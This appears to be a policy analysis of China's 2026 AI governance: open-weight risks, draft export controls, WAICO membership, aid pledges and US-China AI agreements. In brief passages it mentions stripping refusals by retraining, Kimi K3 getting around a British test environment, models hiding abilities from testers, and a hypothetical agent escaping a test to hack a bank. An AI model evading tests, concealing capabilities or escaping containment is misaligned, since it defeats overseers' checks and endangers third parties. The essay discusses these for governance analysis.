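Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that check what users enter and what the model produces. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model on example answers to the requests it used to refuse. The retraining costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. The same method can remove political censorship, which gives the CAC its own reason to worry.

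Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of the Framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. In that version, TC260 warned that flaws in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment may help an honest company that builds on a faulty model, but it doesn't stop criminals from training malicious ones.

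In version 3.0, TC260 states more directly that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no repair can reach every copy. The maker of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers overnight, but the maker of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Criminals who find the flaw useful will keep using the old version.

TC260 also warns that attackers can now run complex cyberattacks by giving orders in ordinary language, and might build autonomous cyberweapons that then spread. It adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. This is a reason to share models, since countries may need strong ones to defend themselves.

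A presenter on CCTV News said that version 3.0 of the Framework sets red lines for people who download and use open models. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar on the programme, spoke generally about balancing safety and innovation but did not say what the red lines prohibit. Whatever they cover, they will have little force, because the Framework is only guidance and Chinese regulators can't supervise someone in another country who runs a copy at home. Honest companies may follow the rules, but the main danger comes from other users.

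### Money and risk

Schaefer describes two pressures that could lead Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models. The first is that each generation of models costs more to train, so companies need more revenue, and closed models bring in more of it. Any cloud company with enough chips can sell access to an open model without having paid for its training. The second is that a more powerful model can do more damage once it is public. Schaefer thinks Xi's keynote showed that China isn't ready to give up open source yet, but she expects more testing of what models can do before companies release them.

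Financial pressure will probably push companies to close their models sooner than the threat of lawsuits will. A company has to pay for training immediately, while the victims of a misused model may live abroad and have no practical way to sue the developer. If companies close their models to earn more, the public will be somewhat safer as a side effect. But a university in Nairobi would then have to rent a Chinese model, and would depend on a foreign supplier as much as if it rented an American one.

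### The launch of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model during the July conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes that the launch "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". A woman at Moonshot's booth told Sacks it was "the next DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese company whose cheap, capable R1 model surprised the world in early 2025. Policymakers in Washington were already uneasy because the two countries had been taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at advanced models.

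DigiChina's editors thought the launch seemed coordinated with the conference. If so, officials were helping to promote one of China's strongest models while their colleagues discussed whether foreigners should have access to such models. Different parts of the government may have wanted different things.

K3 got around a British government test environment in August. Moonshot can correct this kind of behaviour for customers who use the model over the internet, but a copy on somebody else's computer keeps the fault until its owner decides to update it. Testing is therefore much more useful before release than a month afterwards.

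### From private talks to a draft rule

Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. At that stage no rule had been published, and there were only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars.

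Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) attended the talks, which also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The newspaper says the reasons for the talks were national security and keeping control of advanced technology, and that worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos added to the pressure.

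On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for exports of AI that helps find software flaws. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

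A model's size is a crude measure of its danger, since a smaller model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. But size is easy to check, and companies know in advance whether a rule based on it applies to them.

The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches the foreign user.

| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment in the October draft | Can the developer withdraw it later? |
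|---|---|---|
| Online, through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered | Yes |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Not covered | Usually not |
| On servers the Chinese company runs abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence | Yes |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Covered, licence needed | Only with difficulty |
| As a new open release | Covered, but can get an automatic licence | No |
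| As an open model released earlier | Exempt | No |

These rules would be strange if safety were their only aim. A company that wants to install a restricted model for one foreign bank would face more scrutiny than a company that gives the same model to everyone on the internet, even though the bank is a known customer under contract and nobody knows who will download the open model.

#### What is already in force

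The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. But since 16 October, companies have already had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. MOFCOM asks for the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, and the technology's intended use and value. The main items it lists do not include safety tests. These questions suit a sale to a particular buyer much better than an open release, which has no single recipient and no price.

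Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said companies could continue their business "as usual". The notice requires companies to register but mentions no test they must pass, though some headlines implied one by describing the two companies as cleared.

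Zhipu's GLM-5.3 also became available for download around this time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft has therefore not stopped leading Chinese companies from releasing models so far.

### Safety or know-how?

In July, Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about alignment or from fear that technology and know-how would leak. The October draft makes this easier to judge.

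The Commerce Ministry put safety first in its explanation. It used Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks, warned that "non-state actors" could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, and said the controls would keep AI under human control. These are reasonable grounds for banning the export of a malware generator. But the ministry is describing people misusing AI that works as they intend, a danger that has little to do with alignment.

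Other evidence suggests the aim is to protect know-how. The ministry promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes more sense for guarding a technical lead than for safety, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after better models appear. Old hacking tools, however, do become less useful as people repair the flaws they exploit. Global Times quotes Chinese analysts who want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", and officials and experts spoke of protecting such technologies in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

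Automatic licences for open releases are consistent with this, even though they give foreigners the whole model, because the weights don't reveal the training data or most of the methods that produced them. A foreign company that bought a Chinese laboratory could learn both, and companies already have to register such takeovers. The draft therefore fits a government that wants to keep its companies' methods at home while foreigners build on the finished models. Safety is probably a real motive for the narrow bans on cyber tools, but it explains the rest of the draft less well.

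The draft also weakens China's complaint about American chip controls. Chinese officials had objected to stretching the concept of national security too far, without saying which restrictions they would accept. The ministry now says all major economies control such exports to some degree and that China is following common international practice. China can still argue that Washington restricts too much, but it will find it harder to object to export controls on AI in principle.

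In September Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few closed models. Three weeks later, the warning also applied to China. China's Commerce Ministry has promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members, which should reassure Pakistan but does not help poor countries that have not joined.

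### A rule that would serve both aims

A better rule would make open release depend on what a model can do. Before release, testers would remove the safeguards, as a criminal would, and then measure how much the model helps a beginner attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Most models would pass and companies could release them freely, so the university in Nairobi would keep nearly all the benefits.

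A model that failed could still reach people in stages. The company might first offer it online, where staff can watch for abuse and cut off users. It could then give copies to organisations it had checked, such as network defence teams, and publish the weights once defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find. Fair access would require the company to judge applicants from Zambia by the same standards as applicants from Shanghai. Waiting helps with cyberattacks because engineers can repair software, but it helps much less with biological weapons because human bodies can't be repaired in the same way, and some models should probably never be open.

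This would deal with the ordinary case, in which the developer could have discovered the danger but did not test for it. It could still fail if a model hid its abilities from the testers, and a limit in China would achieve little if developers elsewhere released equally dangerous models.

Parts of this rule already exist in Chinese proposals, such as the Shanghai laboratory's voluntary red lines and the tests that Zhang and colleagues want to add to the CAC's filing. The October draft is official and sets different levels of control for exports, but mostly by technology and route. The ministry's explanation does not require a safety test before an open release.

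Every new open release of a restricted model would need a licence, so regulators could ask for test results before granting one. For now, though, the ministry promises that companies using automatic licences will basically be able to export as soon as they file (即报即出), which leaves no time for testing.

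## What developing countries have been offered and have received

Free models are probably the most useful AI that poorer countries have received from China, and Chinese companies released them mostly for commercial reasons. The government has also promised training, centres for applying AI, a weather-warning system and membership of a new international organisation. By early December 2026, some of the training had taken place and the weather system was running in at least one African port, but the organisation was still being set up.

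### The founding of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up preparations for the organization (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

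On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's keynote, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended, and the next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His attendance gave WAICO some authority, though it remains separate from the UN.

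*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 3 November an official at the planning agency's briefing put the number of founding members at 38, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). Guo gave the same figure at the Foreign Ministry six days later. The original 29 and these eight make 37, so either the 29 did not include China or one more country signed in the meantime.

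More than 140 countries sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity building, but only about a quarter as many have joined WAICO. Joining may require a government to pay fees and win its parliament's approval, which sponsoring a resolution does not.

### What the agreement commits members to

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that is supposed to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua reported in July that it would work on three things:

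- building developing countries' AI capacity, the stated priority, through training, joint research and technical cooperation;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects;
- supporting the UN's role and a fairer system of global AI governance.

Ma put drafting guidelines first when he spoke in 2025, but the order has since changed. Capacity building is easier to promote than guidelines to governments that want help and don't want more rules. Standards are still part of the plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source.

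WAICO's aims include safety, but none of its work areas is devoted to it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that WAICO will test models or check whether people can control them. It therefore serves China's goal of fair access to AI much more than the goal of human control.

Xinhua also reported that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or put "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. That assurance suggests some governments worried about having to choose between China and the United States. It also means WAICO probably can't require much of its members, including that China deliver what it has promised.

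#### Votes, money and ratification

The agreement covers WAICO's structure, decision-making and membership, but Xinhua's summary omits the details. According to the summary, members will follow the principle of "sovereign equality", which suggests that they will each have one vote or decide by consensus.

WAICO's funding may matter more than its voting rules. If China pays for nearly everything, it will have a large say in which projects go ahead, even if Laos has an equal vote. Equal contributions would mean that the poorest members help fund an office in Shanghai. China has been open about its unequal power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded and where it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions. Official accounts of WAICO don't specify who pays or who can block decisions.

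The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, according to Xinhua, Guo said that China had been the first to ratify. Treaties of this kind normally need several ratifications before they take effect, so WAICO most likely did not yet exist in law in early November, despite what Xinhua's headline had announced in July. Guo himself spoke of preparations and of moving towards actual operation.

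### Who joined and who stayed out

The largest developing countries known to have signed in July are Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, followed by Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. Stan, citing Reuters, counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the original signatories. The others on the list are three Latin American countries (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) and three European ones (Russia, Belarus and Serbia). If that list is complete, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia did not sign.

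None of these announcements mentions India, whose signature would have been the biggest news of the ceremony, so it almost certainly did not sign. Governments seldom explain why they haven't joined something, so the likely reasons are guesses. India has an unsettled border with China, held its own international AI summit in February 2026, and wants to speak for the Global South itself. Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States and has little reason to annoy Washington by joining an organisation that hasn't started work.

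The members have different reasons for joining. Russia and Iran have long been under heavy American sanctions, so China is more their main supplier of AI than a second one. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Members may also benefit from easier exports of controlled technology, which China's Commerce Ministry has promised for cooperation among them.

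Four months after Indonesia and Brazil signed, the United States included both in its November chip rule. The rule's stated aim is to keep chips from reaching China, so their inclusion should not be read as a punishment for joining. But it gives both governments a stronger reason to want another supplier than they had in July.

### The three pledges of July 2026

In his keynote, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over the next five years. He also promised to build AI application centres with six regional groups and to bring MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, into use in 30 countries, Xinhua reported the same day.

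#### Training

China has offered developing countries 5,000 "opportunities" for AI "training and seminars", in the official English of Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). Over five years, that is 1,000 places a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has about 134 members, so each would get seven or eight places a year if China divided them evenly.

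The courses are also short, at least so far. According to Legal Daily, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning described a course at Peking University from 7 to 12 September as the first step in carrying out the pledge. If all 5,000 places are for six-day courses, they come to 30,000 days of study. A master's student might study for 200 days a year, so the whole pledge would equal about 30 students a year for the developing world. Longer courses would raise this figure a lot, and Xi did not rule them out.

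A six-day seminar can still be useful. An official who is about to buy an AI system for a tax office could learn what to ask the seller, and might save the country more than the course cost. In October Guo said that every country should acquire the "underlying capability" to develop AI on its own, China News Service reported. A seminar is only a first step toward that, because nobody learns to build or repair an AI system in a week.

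Mao also called the September course a "new session", so China was already running similar courses before Xi spoke. Some of the 5,000 places may therefore be part of an existing programme under a new name.

#### Regional centres

The six groups are ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Their memberships overlap, and Egypt belongs to three. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so it could use a centre without joining WAICO. Bangladesh and most Pacific island states belong to none of the six, although the islands are among the countries with the fewest AI specialists.

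Xi did not say where the centres would be, what they would cost or when they would open. They are meant for applying AI, which fits China's general preference for useful AI over the most advanced kind.

#### What the pledges leave out

China News Service's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026) defends the pledges with World Bank figures. High-income countries have 87% of the world's AI models and attract 91% of the venture capital, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data centre capacity. The article argues that the most important shortage is of skilled people, so training is the right place to start.

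That may be true, but none of the three pledges clearly includes computing power. A graduate of the Peking University course who goes home to a country with hardly any data centres will have to rent computing power from abroad, probably from an American or Chinese company. China is short of advanced chips itself, which is the most likely reason it has offered teachers and software instead.

### Earlier programmes and the planning agency's plan

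China was already offering help with AI before July 2026. Xinhua lists a plan to improve ASEAN countries' AI skills from 2025 to 2027 and a programme for AI research with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. It also lists a joint AI laboratory with Russia and an agreement to set up a laboratory for AI in robots with a Greek university and two Chinese companies. Russia and Greece are probably not among the countries Xi had in mind when he spoke of historical injustice, so the official list of AI cooperation includes projects that aren't help for poor countries.

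The NDRC's AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, also from July 2026, is not binding. Because the NDRC's job is to develop China's economy, it will tend to see an AI project in Tanzania partly as a market for Chinese companies, which isn't necessarily bad for Tanzania.

In October China published a progress report on its 2024 capacity-building plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Guo said the report covered two years of results, practical experience and "vivid cases". He also said AI should be used in real settings, solve actual problems and remain useful. This is a good test, but governments that choose their own cases seldom include projects that failed.

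The table separates what China has promised from what it has delivered. The official announcements give no budget for any of the offers, so it is impossible to say which have secure funding.

| Offer | What China announced | Signs of delivery by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | An organisation in Shanghai with capacity building as its priority | 38 founding members; China has ratified; not yet operating in November |
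| Training | 5,000 places over five years | At least one six-day course, in September |
| Regional centres | Centres with six groups | No opening announced in the July or autumn statements |
| MAZU | Use in 30 countries | In use at a port in Djibouti |
| ASEAN skills plan | Three years of work, 2025 to 2027 | Under way on paper; no published count of people or projects |
| Open models | Encouragement of open source | Over 10 billion downloads, mostly the work of companies |

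### MAZU in Djibouti

Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, is the best example of a promise that can be traced to a user. The China Meteorological Administration developed MAZU, the weather-warning system used there. China News Service reports that Mohamed Ali, a dock worker at Doraleh port, used to struggle with sudden storms but now gets warnings 24 hours ahead by text message and on electronic display boards.

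A day's notice gives port crews time to tie down containers, secure the cranes and put off dangerous work. Text messages also reach people with cheap phones, which many of the more ambitious AI services do not. If the system works as described, it meets Guo's test of solving an actual problem, and it doesn't need the world's most advanced model to do so.

However, the evidence is one worker's story in Chinese state media. The warnings can only be judged by comparing them with the weather that followed. If a system catches every storm but also predicts ten that never arrive, dock workers will learn to ignore its warnings. The article leaves out how many storms the system caught, how many false alarms it issued, who pays for the service, and whether Djibouti's own forecasters can correct its mistakes.

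Doraleh is an unusually easy place for China to succeed. Chinese companies built the port, a Chinese state-owned company has a stake in it, and China's navy has a base beside it, so China has its own reasons to want good storm warnings there. Warning inland herders and fishermen in small boats would be a harder and more important test, because nobody else has a commercial reason to do it.

The article appeared three days after Xi's pledge, so Djibouti almost certainly had MAZU already. Xi did not say whether countries that already had the system count towards the 30. If they do, fewer than 30 countries will be receiving it for the first time.

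Djibouti risks little by depending on MAZU. European and American agencies publish weather forecasts that anyone can use, so if China withdrew the system, the port would lose a convenient service but could replace at least part of it. The bigger risk is that local forecasters stop making their own forecasts because the Chinese system does it for them.

### Whether a second supplier makes buyers stronger

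Critics say that China is replacing reliance on American suppliers with reliance on Chinese ones. Defenders answer that a second supplier lets a country bargain instead of taking what it is given. Which side is right depends on how much it costs a country to switch suppliers, and that can change over time.

Suppose an American company charges Tanzania's tax authority $1 million for a year of an AI service, and a Chinese company offers the same service for $600,000. If switching would cost the authority $200,000, the American company has to cut its price to about $800,000 to keep the customer. The authority would then save about $200,000 even if it never bought anything from the Chinese company.

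Suppose the authority does switch. Over five years, its staff learn the Chinese product, its records move into the Chinese company's format, and other software comes to rely on the product. Leaving would then cost $900,000. If the American service still cost $1 million, the Chinese company could raise its price to almost $1.9 million before the authority would save money that year by leaving.

#### Prices and adoption

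Chinese open models have helped buyers in the first way. They are often cheaper than American ones, and a customer who runs a downloaded copy can replace it with another model fairly easily. Xinhua gives the example of Airbnb, the American home rental company, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the model was very good, fast and cheap. Airbnb could have used any American model, so it must have chosen Qwen for its price and quality. Unlike Airbnb, however, many ministries in poor countries lack engineers who could replace Qwen next year.

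The download figure is weaker evidence of adoption. Ten billion is more than the number of people alive, so it must include many repeat and automatic downloads. It also doesn't show how many users are in developing countries.

#### Chips, standards and licences

Using a Chinese model does not end a country's dependence on American hardware. He Dong, the chief economist of a research office that serves ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea, told China News Service that the Asia-Pacific relies heavily on outside suppliers for high-end chips and advanced manufacturing equipment. An Indonesian company that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips depends on both China and the United States. It can bargain only over the model, and it now needs the US government's permission to buy more chips.

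WAICO's work on standards could make it easier or harder for members to change AI suppliers. If they agree on open formats for data and for connecting AI systems, the Tanzanian tax authority can still leave its supplier easily, whichever one it chose. If they instead adopt whatever Chinese products already use, leaving becomes harder for every member. The voting rules matter because small countries that buy AI have the strongest interest in open standards.

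China News Service accuses "certain Western countries" of using access to AI tools to apply pressure. China's draft export rules of October would give Beijing similar leverage, because a Chinese company would need a licence to install one of the largest models on a foreign government ministry's own servers. Beijing may never refuse a licence for political reasons, but a careful buyer would still want a contract that lets it keep the model, take its data out in a usable form and hire somebody else to run the system. Governments rarely publish such contracts, so outsiders can't check how often Chinese or American suppliers agree to these terms.

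#### Local views

Chinese state media have selected most of the opinions that reach the public. After Xi's keynote, Xinhua quoted a dean at Kigali Independent University in Rwanda, who praised China's open models and its support for capacity building. A specialist in digital governance at the University of Antananarivo in Madagascar said that closer exchange between governments, universities and companies would narrow the gap between countries. Xinhua would not have printed a complaint about Chinese suppliers, so the lack of one is little evidence that there are none.

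Indonesia, Vietnam and Brazil all joined WAICO while keeping close economic ties with the United States, which suggests that their governments see China as an additional option. On present evidence, that view looks right for open models. Acting on it would be riskier for a country that bought its data centre, cloud service, model and staff training from one Chinese group.

### What the United States offers

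The American offer is mostly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with federal loans and guarantees to help buyers. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. China has the same concern about dependence on American AI.

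The American package is probably worth much more to a middle-income country with money to spend than anything in Xi's three pledges, because it includes the best chips in large numbers. It is much less useful to Djibouti, which can't afford a large data centre but can use a free weather warning now. The November chip rule has also made the American offer less attractive to Indonesian and Brazilian companies.

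A sensible government would take training from China, chips from the United States and whichever model is cheaper, and WAICO's rules apparently allow this. American packages may make it harder, because a country that buys everything from chips to applications in one contract will find it expensive to replace any single part. The critics expect dependence on China to begin in the same way.

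## What China and the United States have agreed on AI

Chinese and American companies make nearly all of the most capable AI models, so only their two governments can agree on limits for them. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises, so either government could drop them without breaking a treaty.

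### Statements from 2023 to 2025

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and mentioned problems of control and of "alignment with human intent". China endorsed this concern about alignment more than two years before Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI. But Britain led the drafting, and the signatories promised only to study the risks together.

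Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise is believable because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It is also easy to keep formally, because a president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still make the decision, even with little time to check the warning.

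In February 2025 China joined about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement dealt mostly with access, openness and sustainability, and only a little with catastrophic risk. China's signature is therefore more relevant to its position on fair access than to its position on human control, and the American refusal is weak evidence about whether Washington would accept narrower safety measures.

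### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments had also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Trump raised the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three planned topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Afterwards Trump said he and Xi had discussed working together on guardrails. When a reporter asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two countries had no standard guardrails, so his answer gave their officials little guidance.

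In September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's Commerce Ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva. Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, which gives the AI talks senior backing but makes it easier for either side to trade safety commitments for concessions on tariffs or chips.

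On 24 September, the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department). Xi then said publicly that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the private talks, Trump sounds much closer to Xi, saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain dialogue on it (quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House had not published its own account by the next morning. Trump may well have said this, but the evidence comes from the Chinese government, which wanted him to say it.

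### Two versions of the September agreement

Both governments published lists of the summit's achievements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. The State Council published the same wording on AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

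| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |
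| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

The sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The main difference is the name they use for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. China does not seem to have adopted his term, regardless of what Xi said in the meeting.

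AI researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, but Washington's definition also covers a chatbot that recommends restaurants. This difference does little harm while the two sides are only talking, but it could matter in a treaty, because a promise never to build superintelligence would rule out far more systems under Washington's definition.

The United States accepted talks with China but rejected the kind of global framework that Xi had called for in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

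CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### How an incident channel might work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in Shanghai and breaks into a bank's computers in Chicago. American officials can trace the attack to China but can't tell whether a spy, a criminal or the agent itself is responsible. A quick call from Beijing might stop them from retaliating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

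But the Soviet leader could be expected to know whether he had launched a missile. Chinese officials might not know about the agent, because Chinese laboratories have little clear duty to report such accidents. American officials could be just as unaware of an agent from California.

The Americans would also have to believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would say it was an accident too. The company's records of what the agent did would be much better evidence than an official's word. But those records might reveal how the agent works, so the company would be reluctant to give them to a rival government. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share.

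The channel also works only if each side answers the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September texts do not specify what counts as an incident, who must report it or how quickly. If the two countries settle these points well, the channel could be the most useful thing they have agreed on AI, because it would help even if they still distrusted each other.

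### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. They talked for about an hour amid new friction over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Xi said that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control, according to the official Chinese account reprinted in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Coordination goes slightly further than the exchange of views they had agreed on in September, but Xi named no specific risk and proposed no measure. In the same account, Trump asks for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account keeps Trump's term when reporting his remarks but uses "AI" when reporting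 Xi's.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong rules to restrain the technology. These statements could be consistent, since he could reject worldwide regulation and still agree with Xi on a few dangers that both countries should avoid. But nobody has described the guardrails, so they don't restrain either country, and the official Chinese account does not mention them.

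#### Bessent's account of military AI

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen a day later, in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

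A rule about "any" decision would be much broader than a rule about "major" operations. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The broader rule would seem to forbid this, and neither navy is likely to give it up. The narrower one would allow it, but might also allow a small drone to choose and kill a single person.

The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have accurately described a private conversation, or he may have turned Xi's usual phrase about human control into something more definite. China published its promise on nuclear weapons after Lima, so its silence this time suggests that the understanding is looser than Bessent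 made it sound.

#### Did the November exchange take place?

The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place as a small part of an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs.

If the governments meant a session between officials, there was no public sign of one by early December. China's Commerce Ministry had announced the September talks on AI, and it announced the new US-China Board of Trade's 13 November video meeting within a week, so it would probably have mentioned a second round of AI talks. Officials may have met quietly, which would be reasonable if they were discussing how models can be used in attacks. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

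### Military AI in Chinese policy and practice

In December 2021, China set out its policy on military AI in a position paper for UN arms talks. It asked governments to keep weapons under human control, to hold people responsible for their use, and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called on major powers in particular to be "prudent and responsible" with AI in the military field.

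The definitions allow a good deal more than these principles suggest. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a paper that year it gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in their operation;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
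- they learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect.

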